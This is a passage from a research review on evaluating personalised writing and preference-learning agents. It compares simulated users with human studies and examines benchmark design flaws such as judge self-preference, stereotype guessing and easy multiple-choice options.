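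It takes many more tasks to reach a conclusion about one particular user. Romanova and colleagues calculated how much each of their 323 users gained from having their own history instead of a random user's. A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect, but the effect was almost as concentrated when the researchers redistributed the individual results among the users at random. With only about five test articles per user, most of the apparent differences between users were noise, so the 51% is little evidence that personalisation works very well for a few people and hardly at all for the rest. PLUME also has five texts per user, so it can show that a method tends to succeed by accident, but it can seldom show that the method did so with a given user.

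## Do results from simulated users hold for people?

Simulated users are fairly reliable for telling apart methods that differ a lot, but much less so for estimating how much a method would help people. They are also often wrong about what an individual wants. The most direct evidence on personalised writing comes from Gröner and Chiou, who had people and GPT-4o edit summaries for the same audiences and got conflicting results.

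### The same task for people and GPT-4o

In both experiments, the agent summarised an encyclopedia article and the user edited the summary to suit an audience. Two audiences appeared in both: young children watching an educational television programme, and busy managers. GPT-4o was always the agent, and it used one of three methods:

- No learning. The agent ignored earlier edits.
- Learning from examples. The prompt contained up to five of the user's most recent edits, each with the original draft.
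- Rolling preferences. After each edit, the agent listed the preferences it inferred and merged them into a running list, which it followed in the next summary.

The main score was the BERTScore between the draft and the edited version, so a draft the user left unchanged scored 1. When GPT-4o played the user, both learning methods helped after a single edit but did not improve further over the rest of the 20 articles.

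For the second experiment, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 adults in the United States. Each person had ten summaries to edit for one audience, and rated how suitable each draft was before editing it. Of the 64 who finished, the researchers excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged, leaving 30 people.

| Method | People | Change in BERTScore from the first summary to the last |
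|---|---|---|
| No learning | 9 | No significant change (p = 0.29) |
| Learning from examples | 13 | No significant change (p = 0.31) |
| Rolling preferences | 8 | Improved (p = 0.003) |

Gröner and Chiou distrust the one improvement. Everyone in that group seemed to edit by cutting sentences, with little or no rewording, which keeps the BERTScore high because the rest of the draft stays intact. That group's method also made people wait longer for each summary, and the exclusions removed a disproportionate number of its members. The researchers suspect those who remained were tired or not very invested in the task. They conclude that neither learning method helped people, which contradicts the simulation.

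In one of their examples, a participant edited a draft about NotebookLM, Google's tool for taking notes and summarising documents, for children's television. The instructions were to make the text exciting and fun, but the participant hastily cut it to two dry sentences that still contained the phrase "AI-driven product". From this edit, the agent inferred 11 preferences, including a factual tone and a lack of imagery or figurative language. The list describes the edit quite well, but following it would make the next summary less suitable for children.

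### How people and GPT-4o edited for children

The edited summaries themselves also differed:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edited summaries | 130 | 180 |
| Average length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Flesch reading ease | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.75 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o's versions were nearly twice as long as people's and, by the Flesch formula, easier to read. The lower score for people's versions doesn't necessarily mean that people thought children could cope with harder text, since someone who only deletes sentences keeps the draft's long words. The last row is partly a result of length, because a longer text repeats more words. The differences were much smaller for managers.

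Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's writing as more extreme and more consistent than people's. These qualities make a preference easier to infer, which may be why one example was enough in the simulation.

But lazy editing doesn't explain every failure. One participant in the group that used examples was still rewriting thoroughly at the tenth summary, which was about Emojli, a messaging app that allowed only emojis. The agent's draft mentioned "venture capital offers" and "amassing 70,000 reserved usernames". The participant turned this into a chatty story about "two funny YouTubers", with a question to the audience and 13 emojis. The agent had this person's recent edits in its prompt but still didn't write in their informal style.

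People's ratings of the drafts also raise doubts about the scores, because they correlated only weakly with BERTScore (0.37) and edit distance (−0.32). Effort probably explains some of this, since a person can find a draft unsuitable and still change very little. If so, edit cost, PRELUDE's main score, measures satisfaction less well for people than for a simulated user who never tires.

### How much the experiment can show

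The experiment is too small to establish that learning doesn't help people. The 130 summaries for children, at ten per person, came from 13 people, so each method had only four or five people editing for children. A moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Gröner and Chiou also compared each group's first summary with its last, but didn't test whether the groups with learning improved more than the group without it.

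The researchers excluded the 16 people who accepted the first summary without editing it. They assumed that this summary always needed editing, because the agent had learned nothing yet, but an ordinary summary may already suit a manager. Excluding these people also lowers the first summary's average score, which makes any later improvement look larger. The researchers' conclusions stayed the same when they included these people. They report p = 0.002 for rolling preferences in this larger sample, but their test statistic (2.24 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.02.

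The two experiments also differed in what people and the simulated user were given. People could read the original article, while the simulated user's prompts contained only the summary. For the children's audience, only the instructions given to people called for an open question. People were also told not to spend too long on each summary. Both learning methods were simplified and left out CIPHER's search for similar documents, so the experiments didn't test CIPHER or PROSE themselves. GPT-4o was the only model used.

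The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o, with these prompts, edits differently from people, but much weaker evidence that learning from people's edits fails.

### The human checks of PRELUDE and PROSE

The papers that introduced CIPHER and PROSE also report tests with people, and these agreed with their simulations:

| Comparison | People | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER against imitation | 7 raters | 15 pairs | CIPHER won 73.3% |
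| CIPHER against the oracle | 7 raters | 15 pairs | CIPHER won 23.7% |
| Editing of CIPHER's and the oracle's texts | 3 editors | 20 texts | 211 tokens of edits for CIPHER, 98 for the oracle |
| PROSE plus imitation against imitation | 16 participants | 20 pairs | PROSE plus imitation won 69.4% |
| PROSE plus imitation against CIPHER | 16 participants | 20 pairs | PROSE plus imitation won 91.8% |

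For the first two rows, Gao and colleagues took three summaries per document source from the last 50 rounds and counted each pair as a win for the text that most raters preferred. A win rate of 73.3% is 11 of 15 pairs. If the two methods were equally good, CIPHER would win at least 11 pairs about 6% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that CIPHER is better.

The 23.7% can't be right as described, because three wins out of 15 would be 20% and four would be 26.7%. It isn't the share of individual votes either, because 25 of the 105 votes would be 23.8%. It is most likely a misprint for 26.7%. Either way, the raters clearly preferred the oracle.

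The editing test is more informative because its results can be compared with the simulated user's edits. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's texts and 76.7% of the oracle's unchanged. If each agent supplied ten texts, which would fit these percentages, people changed an average of about 21 tokens in each of CIPHER's texts and 10 in each of the oracle's. GPT-4, the simulated user in the main experiment, changed about 165 and 33. Both edited CIPHER's texts more than the oracle's, but GPT-4 changed five times as many tokens and people only about twice as many.

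This comparison is rough because GPT-4's averages cover all 200 rounds, including the early ones when CIPHER had learned little, and there were only three editors. But it is consistent with the results of Gröner and Chiou. Simulated users edit more than people do, so a saving measured in their tokens probably overstates the work a person would save. The editors also saw no texts from an agent that doesn't learn, so we can't tell how much editing CIPHER saved them.

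Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used more people, aged 19 to 58, three of whom were machine learning researchers. Participants compared the agents' final texts for two of PLUME's five summary users and two of its four email users, with five runs for each. The paper calls the winning method "PLUME+ICL", evidently a mistake for PROSE plus imitation. The team sees the results as support for its simulated evaluation, but still calls for a full-scale trial with people. The human study didn't include PROSE without imitation, so it doesn't show how good PROSE's descriptions are on their own.

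### Why the results disagree

Gao and colleagues told their raters which style to prefer. The instructions began "Assume that the writing style you prefer is", followed by the hidden preference. A rater who had just read "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" only had to check which text had the bullet points. Gröner and Chiou gave their participants an audience and a goal, and left them to decide what these meant for the text. With the same instructions for a children's audience, one participant wrote a story full of emojis and another kept two dry sentences.

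Editing also takes more effort than judging, because an editor who prefers a playful summary has to write it rather than just choose it. Many will stop at something acceptable, as in the hot dog example.

A more basic difference is who taught the agent. The agents in the PRELUDE and PROSE papers learned from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and people saw only the finished texts. In Gröner and Chiou's experiment, the agent had to learn from people. The earlier checks therefore support the claim that texts which satisfy a simulated user also look better to a person who knows the preference, but they don't test whether the agent could have learned that preference from the person's edits. It is quite possible that people can recognise a good children's summary but make edits that teach an agent very little about writing one.

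An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the six components of the children's preference and asking them to edit the drafts. One copy of CIPHER would learn from their edits and another from GPT-4's edits of the same drafts. If new raters preferred the texts from the copy that learned from GPT-4, the simulated user's thoroughness would account for some of the reported success.

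### One model as user, agent and judge

In PRELUDE, GPT-4 was both the agent and the user. In PLUME, GPT-4o filled both roles and was also the judge. Using the same model in several roles could inflate the results, because the judge might score its own model's text too highly, or the agent might more easily infer preferences from writing that resembles its own.

PLUME's results show little sign of the first problem. When the agents received the true preference, GPT-4o as judge gave its own texts an average component match of 1.83, while the other three models averaged between 1.82 and 1.85. But all these scores are close to the maximum of 2, which leaves little room for a difference to show.

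The second problem is harder to rule out. PROSE rewrites a draft until it resembles the user's text, which may be easier when the same model wrote both. Its descriptions had an average preference similarity of 1.91 with GPT-4o and about 1.6 with the next-best models. CIPHER's descriptions showed no such advantage for GPT-4o, so the judge isn't simply scoring its own phrasing higher. But GPT-4o was also the most capable of the four models, so either its ability or its familiarity with its own writing could explain PROSE's result. This makes it less certain that PROSE improves with better models.

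Studies of other tasks find that using the same model as judge and agent affects scores more than rankings. *GAUGE* (2026) compared the ratings that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to the same agents. Claude gave higher ratings than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider, on a seven-point scale, when the agent was also a Claude model. The two judges still ranked the agents in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.92.

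A judge's bias is only part of the problem when the simulated user comes from the same family too. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore replaced the user and the judge together and reran every conversation. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in all three attempts:

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
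| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Claude came first every time, and its lead was no larger when it also played the user and judge, so *Claw-Eval* finds no bias towards Claude. GPT-5.4 scored below Gemini when either of the other models played those roles, but 13 points above it when GPT-5.4 played them itself. This could be bias or, with only three agents, a coincidence, but it shows that the ranking below the winner can change even when the winner doesn't. Scores also varied by up to 32 points depending on which model played the user and judge, so a score from one benchmark setup can't be compared with a score from another.

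Training can pass on a similar bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judge models favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is especially hard to detect for subjective questions. An agent trained on a simulated user's edits could benefit in the same way if the judge is related to the model simulating the user. Misra and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing their agents with a simulated user from a different model family.

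Models do not always favour their own work when they act as judges. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested five models as judges of documents that people had written with an assistant's help, and none showed this bias. A researcher who reuses PLUME should therefore measure the bias, which requires at least one simulated user and one judge from other model families.

### How well simulated users stand in for individuals

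Using different models removes the circularity, but the simulated user may still behave unlike a person. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues measures this for individuals. GPT-4o received each participant's background and their description of what they wanted from an AI model, then ranked the same four models. In one version it read the participant's conversations with the models, and in another it had its own conversations with them.

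| Source of the ranking | Matches the person's favourite | Agreement with the person's full ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

The last row compares the person's numerical rating and ranking of the same conversations. The two agreed about the favourite in just over two thirds of cases, so no simulation could be expected to reach 100%. GPT-4o was still much closer to chance than to this level of agreement.

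Across all participants, GPT-4o's estimates of each model's popularity had a correlation of at least 0.98 with those from people. But there were only four models, and one version of the simulation reversed the top two. People slightly preferred the model that had also learned from the individual's preferences to the one that had learned only from everyone's together. A researcher who relied on that simulation would have concluded that individual personalisation made the model worse.

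Dou and colleagues report more encouraging results, partly for a writing task. They collected 459 conversations in which people wrote emails, blog posts or creative pieces with an assistant, then had GPT-4o simulate these users. When GPT-4o had only basic information about the person and the task, ratings of the assistants based on its conversations had a correlation of 0.55 with people's ratings. A detailed profile of the person's preferences for the document and writing habits raised the correlation to 0.70.

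That correlation is for 27 averages, one for each combination of nine assistants and three document types, so it doesn't show that the simulation could predict one person's opinion. When two people wrote on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed in 78.5% of cases. The profiles also came from the conversations that GPT-4o was imitating, and a researcher testing a new agent wouldn't have those conversations.

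The profiles made the simulated users less wordy, but their messages were still longer than people's, which averaged 33 words. When GPT-4o reasoned before each message, its messages averaged 124 words without a profile and 58 with one. GPT-4o also had trouble imitating grammar mistakes and sentence fragments. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites growing evidence that models trained to follow instructions make predictable, cooperative and well-organised users. It also reports that some researchers now train simulated users on human data instead.

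Simulated users can make a test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, who were rarely frustrated or unclear and gave more positive feedback. But in *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that, on retail tasks from the same benchmark, tests with simulated users overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Researchers therefore cannot correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount.

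### Do people recognise their own preferences?

Researchers can show real users the inferred preference and ask whether it is right. *From Weights to Words*, a July 2026 study by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, tested how far such approval can be trusted. In the study, 449 people made 20 choices between films, and another 450 made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas. A statistical model inferred each person's preferences on ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour for films.

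For each topic, two of the three groups saw three of these inferences in words after every choice. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could adjust it on a five-level scale. At the end, people in both groups compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that used only their choices. The researchers also measured how well each version of the model predicted choices they had held back.

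| Choices | Feedback | Preference for the summary that used feedback | Change in correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Keep or remove | +0.47 | +4.5 points |
| Dilemmas | Five levels | +0.64 | +2.3 points |
| Films | Keep or remove | +1.07 | −0.7 points |
| Films | Five levels | +1.37 | +2.6 points |

The preferences are averages on a six-point scale, where a positive number means people preferred the summary that used feedback. They preferred it in all four groups, and in three of them the feedback also improved the predictions. This supports the idea behind CIPHER and PROSE that a user can usefully correct a preference written in words.

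The remaining group, who could keep or remove inferences about films, clearly preferred a summary that predicted their choices no better. The group with the largest gain in accuracy had the weakest preference for its summary. Approval is therefore a poor measure of a description's accuracy. One likely reason is that the summary drew on statements the person had just approved, so it was bound to sound familiar.

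The models in the two columns aren't exactly the same, because Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the settings for the prediction test after people had seen the summaries. Choices are also an imperfect standard. Someone may know that they like slow, emotional films and still pick comedies when they're tired, so a summary that describes their taste correctly could fail to predict their choices.

A parent who approves the note "playful stories with simple words" confirms only that it sounds right. A stronger test would be to give the parent unlabelled summaries in random order, some written with the note and some without, and see which ones they read to their child unchanged.

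## How are hidden preferences tested when the model must ask or remember?

People also reveal what they want when they answer an assistant's questions or mention something while asking for help with a different task. As with edits, researchers can use a hidden preference to test how well an agent learns from this evidence.

In the children's case, asking should be much quicker than learning from corrections. If the agent asked who the summary was for, the user would say a five-year-old, and most of the preference specified in PRELUDE would follow from that. But the agent has to ask without being told to, and then use the answer.

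### Asking before answering

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) turns ten existing tests of mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning into tests of personalisation. It keeps the same problems but gives each simulated user hidden preferences about how the answer should be explained. Each component of a preference has a desired value, such as "little jargon", and a weight. The weights add up to 1. The preference can change with the situation. For example, someone may want precise medical terms while studying for an exam and plain words in an emergency.

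An LLM judge grades the answer on each component, with 5 as the best grade. If component j has weight wⱼ and grade gⱼ, the score is the weighted sum:

alignment = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Suppose plain language has a weight of 0.7 and gets a 4, and empathy has a weight of 0.3 and gets a 2. The answer then scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

Each model was tested in three conditions. In the baseline, it answered without knowing the user's preferences. In the oracle condition, it was given them. In discovery, it could first ask the user questions for up to five turns, and the user replied truthfully but volunteered nothing. The main result, normalised alignment, is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and oracle scores that discovery closed: 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline).

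Li and colleagues ran ten tests on each of 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2025 or earlier, which gave 210 results. On average, asking questions closed only about 7% of the gap. The best result was 40%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on problems from a mathematics competition. In 61 cases (29.0%) the result was negative, which means the answers fitted the user worse after the conversation than the generic answers had. Each result is an average over many users and problems, so this doesn't mean that 29% of individual conversations went wrong. Six of the 61 negative results are less than one percentage point below zero and could easily be due to chance.

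Li and colleagues think the models over-corrected by changing parts of the answer that were already acceptable. For example, a generic explanation may be fairly plain and reassuring. A model that has just learned that the user dislikes jargon could make it extremely plain and lose the reassurance.

The models also asked few questions, about 1.4 to 1.5 on average. Those that asked more tended to produce better-fitting answers (a correlation of 0.45). But when models had to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more helped with social reasoning and made alignment worse in mathematics and science. This forced test is better evidence than the correlation, because a model that chooses to ask more may also be better at using the replies. Mathematics itself may not be the problem, since the competition mathematics problems had the highest average gain of the ten tests, at 12%, while another mathematics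 test had one of the lowest, at 2%.

#### What personalising does to correctness

Because the original problems have right answers, the researchers could also check whether personalising made models less accurate. Accuracy was 65.2% for the baseline, 61.8% for the oracle and 60.1% after the model asked questions. The oracle holds no conversation, so most of the loss seems to come from following the preference. The loss was largest on the competition problems, at 12.1%, whereas accuracy on one test of common sense rose by 5.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason for the loss is that a preference can rule out the method a model would normally use. For example, an explanation for a beginner may have to avoid calculus.

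A children's summary has no single right answer, so PRELUDE and PLUME can't measure this cost.

#### How sound is the hidden preference?

PrefDisco's weakest point is its choice of components. A language model decided which components mattered for each problem, and its choices apparently matched the majority of three human annotators only 61.5% of the time, when guessing would match about half the time. Some agents may therefore have lost points for not asking about things few people care about.

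The main results also don't show what the agent concluded about the user. An agent could ask about jargon, misunderstand the reply and still write an answer that suits the user. In one of the methods in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), the agent that asks the questions must write a profile of the user, with supporting evidence for each preference, and a second assistant uses the profile to write the answer. A researcher could score the profile separately from the answer, which would show whether the agent had understood the user.

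Generic answers remain hard to beat in more recent work. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator with no knowledge of the user preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons. An evaluator who saw the true profile still preferred the generic answer in 54.8%. Personalised answers did best when there had been no earlier conversation, probably because a conversation already reveals some of what the profile contains.

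### Twenty questions about a user

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's work after every question. The agent asks one question, the user answers, and the agent writes a complete response outside the conversation. A judge then decides whether the response meets all the hidden preferences. If it does, the test ends in success. Otherwise, the agent asks another question, up to a limit.

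They used this procedure for three tasks. One is the game of 20 Questions, where the hidden truth is an object such as a fruit or a landmark. In the other two, the agent recommends something (such as a restaurant) or summarises a text for a user with hidden preferences. GPT-4o played the user and the judge, and the agents were four small models from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across models and topics:

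| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, topic known | 62% | 95% |
| 20 Questions, topic hidden | 7% | 97% |
| Recommendation, one preference | 53% | 100% |
| Recommendation, three preferences | 17% | 93% |
| Summary, two preferences | 53% | 93% |
| Summary, three preferences | 44% | 93% |

The order of the questions affected how soon a model found the preference. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, and found the preference after three questions. Qwen2.5-7B responded to the user's interest in Indian food by asking about regions, regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question.

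Agents had difficulty using preferences as well as asking about them. In the failed recommendations that Tsaknakis and colleagues examined, the agent most often forgot or contradicted a preference the user had already stated, or applied it only in part. In those cases the agent had identified the preference but wrote a recommendation that didn't fit it.

An agent gets up to ten attempts at a recommendation and succeeds as soon as one passes, which makes accidental success more likely. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing by luck, the agent would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) without learning anything.

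The medical questions show signs of this. Mistral-7B succeeded for 93% of users with three hidden preferences and asked an average of 2.3 questions, with each failure counted as ten, so its successful conversations averaged fewer than two questions. A user can reveal two preferences in one reply, but a cautious medical answer probably also met some preferences by default. A draft written before the first question would show how often that happens, but the test doesn't include one. The judge is another possible cause, since it followed its instructions in only 74% of conversations in checks by three Claude models.

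In another version of the summary task, which is more like PRELUDE, the user could comment on the agent's drafts. Success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. Tsaknakis and colleagues regard such engaged users as unrealistic, but even their passive user sometimes helped the agent. For a news story about an injured dog, the agent offered a choice between the dog's survival and the resilience of animals in general. The user chose neither and asked for the medical details, one of the hidden preferences.

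### Remembering what the user let slip

An assistant with a long history of conversations may not need to ask about a user's preferences. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 simulated users who reveal their preferences while getting help with emails, translations and other everyday tasks. For instance, a request to polish an email might show what the user likes to eat. The histories contain up to 32,000 tokens, or 128,000 with added conversations about programming and mathematics. At the end, the user asks a new question, and the assistant either writes an answer or picks from four reasonable ones, only one of which suits that user.

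GPT-5 and its smaller versions answered correctly 40% to 55% of the time, although the paper's summary gives 37% to 48% for leading models. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't significantly improve accuracy, so the models' main difficulty was probably interpreting the hints rather than finding them in a long text. Accuracy was only 17.5% when a message expressed someone else's preference, compared with 42.1% when it expressed the user's own. For example, if a parent pasted in a colleague's email full of bullet points, the agent would have to realise that the preference for bullet points was the colleague's.

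#### Preferences that contradict a stereotype

Jiang and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the history. This rules out guessing from the question alone, but the history also reveals the user's job, age and background, and an agent can guess from those. Each user therefore has some preferences that fit the stereotype of such a person, some that contradict it and some that are neutral:

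| Type of preference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Contradicts the stereotype | 33.0% |

An agent that has understood the conversations should get all three types right, while one that guesses from the user's background will get only the stereotypical preferences right. The difference in accuracy between stereotypical preferences and the other two types shows how much an agent relies on guessing.

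It is possible to make a rough estimate of how much the models inferred. Suppose that they identified the preference in a share *r* of cases, followed the stereotype in a share *s*, and otherwise picked one of four answers at random. Suppose also that following the stereotype is always right for preferences that fit it and always wrong for those that contradict it:

accuracy when the stereotype fits = *r* + *s* + (1 − *r* − *s*) / 4

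accuracy when it is contradicted = *r* + (1 − *r* − *s*) / 4

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *s* = 15.9%, and the second equation then gives *r* ≈ 16%. The neutral preferences, where a stereotype doesn't help, give an estimate of about 22%. Both estimates are imprecise because they treat every question as multiple choice, but they are far below the accuracies in the table.

GPT-5 wrote the conversations and may have expressed stereotype-breaking preferences less clearly, which would also make them harder to identify. A researcher could check this by giving a model only the conversation that contains the hint. If accuracy were then equal for all three types, unclear hints would not explain the difference.

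By this classification, PLUME's preference for ampersands is neutral, and PRELUDE's preference about writing for children is stereotypical. A parent who wanted serious stories without jokes or talking animals would be a better test.

#### Later models

Stereotypes still influence newer models. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5, inferred things about a user without good evidence. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes and 37.0% for users who contradicted them, and all 12 models had a higher rate for users who fitted them.

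Researchers still use PersonaMem-v2 to compare ways of storing a user's history, as in *HabitusMem* (2026) and *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). Scores are much higher on *PERMA* (2026), another multiple-choice test of remembered preferences, where Kimi-K2.5 got 88.2%, GLM-5 81.1% and MiniMax-M2.5 79.7%. These results don't show that the newer models would do better on PersonaMem-v2, because its questions and histories are different.

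*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) adds conditions between the baseline and the oracle. It tests 54 models with no history, a short history, a long history, a history plus an explicit profile, and a summary of survey answers, which serves as the oracle. A model that does badly with the long history but well once it has the profile can use a preference but has trouble inferring one.

### How openly the user reveals the preference

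In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly the user expresses the same preference. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 simulated users and 1,300 preferences. One user finds gym routines dull and would rather dance at community events. The table shows how this user reveals that preference, and gives scores from a small experiment with Qwen3-235B. The scores, from 1 to 5, measure whether the model's answer shows awareness of the preference. The model used one of two memory methods. Retrieval looks up the five most relevant earlier exchanges, while Mem0 is a program that extracts and stores details from past conversations.

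| Form | What the user does | Retrieval | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | Tells the assistant that gym workouts are monotonous and dancing is better | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Mention in context | Asks for weekend ideas and brings up the same preference later | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hint | Wonders how anyone can face a treadmill every day | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Experience over time | Plans to try the gym, then later reports having more fun in a flash mob | 3.70 | 4.29 |

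In the main experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did worse as the user became less explicit, although the last two forms were about equally hard. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B showed no consistent decline. Guo and colleagues suggest that these models rarely looked for preferences when they wrote freely, so how the user had expressed them made little difference.

The hints were clear enough that people who read only the relevant conversation picked the right answer 96% to 98% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did about as well. When the history was long, one sentence reminding the GPT-5 models to recall the user's preferences helped them about as much as worked examples or retrieval. Some of their failures therefore happened because they didn't use the preference without a reminder.

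The judge scores awareness of the preference separately from alignment, which is how well the content fits the preference. High alignment with low awareness could mean that the agent succeeded by accident. However, the judge assesses awareness mainly by whether the answer mentions the preference. An agent that recommended a dance class because of the preference, but didn't say so, would look the same as one that recommended it by luck.

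RealPref also includes preferences that the user never reveals but that supposedly follow from her other preferences. One user likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up, so she is assumed to prefer independent films to blockbusters. Models did worse on questions about these unrevealed preferences. This may not be a fault, since someone can enjoy both quirky hotels and blockbusters. RealPref rewards the kind of plausible guess that PersonaMem-v2's stereotype-breaking cases penalise.

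### What multiple choice hides

Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite their multiple-choice questions without any history. It got 56.3% right, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. In the question about exercise, for example, three options are gym classes, a structured home programme and a weightlifting schedule, and the fourth is dancing at community events. The model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. An odd one out is hard to avoid when the user dislikes something, because the wrong options all have to contain it.

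A blind score like this is a better baseline than random guessing. If a model scored 80% with the history, it would seem to have closed 73% of the gap between chance and a perfect score. But it would have closed only 54% of the gap between the blind score and a perfect score.

The researchers also turned each question into a true-or-false version that shows only one option, so the model can't compare options. The blind score on this version was 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 67.9% with the history, in a repeated run on 30% of the benchmark.

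Wrong options can also be too easy to reject. *APeB* (2026), which tests how well agents choose items for users, finds that when the wrong options are picked at random, an agent can often find the right item by roughly matching it to the request. The test is harder when the wrong options would suit a similar user, much as a similar user's history is a stricter control than a random one.

Even a well-made multiple-choice question doesn't test whether the agent can produce a suitable text. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions alone, and it did 13.1% worse on open-ended ones than a model trained on both. The options can also help an agent answer correctly when it has only partly identified the preference. Suppose an agent must choose among four summaries of the budget article, only one of which is a children's story. If its note on the user is "likes brief,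 cheerful texts", it would probably choose the story. If asked to write its own summary, it would produce two upbeat sentences for adults.

### A preference made of numbers

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) replaced the written preference with a vector, or list of numbers. Its system summarises product reviews for shoppers and sorts review sentences into ten topics, such as appearance or ease of use. Each simulated user has a weight for every topic, and the weights add up to 1. The user rates each summary between 0 and 1, but the system never sees the weights.

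The system starts with equal weights and updates its estimate after each rating. For topic k,

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × (rating − usual rating) × zₖ)

where zₖ is the topic's share of the review sentences behind the summary, and η sets the size of the step. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a summary mostly about durability gets an unusually high rating, the weight for durability rises. A language model turns the chosen sentences into a summary but takes no part in the learning.

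The researchers measured the fit with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(w, z) = (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) / (|w| × |z|)

Here w is the hidden preference, z contains the topic shares of the chosen sentences, and |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A score of 1 means that the topic shares are exactly proportional to the weights. Weak agreement can still give a fairly high score. If a user's weights for three topics were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sentences divided equally between the topics would score 0.85.

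The system learned from 100 ratings per user for ten users, then chose sentences about 50 new products. Across 2,500 comparisons, the sentences it chose had an average similarity of 0.742 to the hidden preference, compared with 0.513 for a generic profile that weights every topic equally. The personalised choice was closer in 76.6% of cases. These figures describe the chosen sentences, so they don't directly show how accurately the system estimated the user's preference. The comparison also has no oracle that chooses sentences using the true preference, so it doesn't show the highest similarity possible. Some products may have too few reviews on the right topics for any system to get near 1.

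#### What a vector makes measurable

If the hidden preference is a vector, a researcher can compare it with both the system's estimate and the chosen sentences on the same scale, without an LLM judge. PLUME needs two different ratings for those comparisons. A vector also shows how much the user cares about each component, whereas a phrase such as "short sentences, playful language" gives no order of importance.

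A test can also simulate a gradual change in preference. Roy and colleagues moved a simulated user's interest from one topic to another over a series of rounds. The estimate lagged behind the change, and only the version that chose sentences partly at random recovered well. The version that always chose the best match for its current estimate tended to keep showing the old topic, so it got little evidence about the new one. CIPHER could get stuck in a similar way when the user accepted a draft and CIPHER saved its own phrase as correct.

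The main difficulty is that the simulated ratings came from the same ten topics that the system used for learning. When independent evaluators supplied the ratings, learning still raised the average rating, but only by 0.002 to 0.022. The smallest gain came in a test where the system's starting estimate was already very close to the target. Roy and colleagues prove a limit on how far the system's losses can exceed those of the true preference, but they state that this doesn't show that the system recovers that preference.

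A language model seems to be poor at this kind of learning if it only has the ratings in its prompt. With recent selections and ratings in its prompt, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, ended with an average rating of 0.474, compared with 0.468 without them. The system with explicit weights reached 0.701.

### Would these designs work for a target style?

Each source of evidence suits different parts of a preference, and each lets a model guess correctly by luck in a different way. The table applies these sources to a user who wants PLUME's version of the children's summaries, with ampersands.

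| Evidence | What the agent could easily learn | What it would probably miss | How it could succeed by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own texts | The ampersands and the steps | Why the user writes this way | Copying earlier texts |
| Answers to questions | The child's age | The ampersands | Writing several drafts until one passes |
| Old conversations | That there is a young child at home | Which texts are for the child | Following a stereotype of parents |
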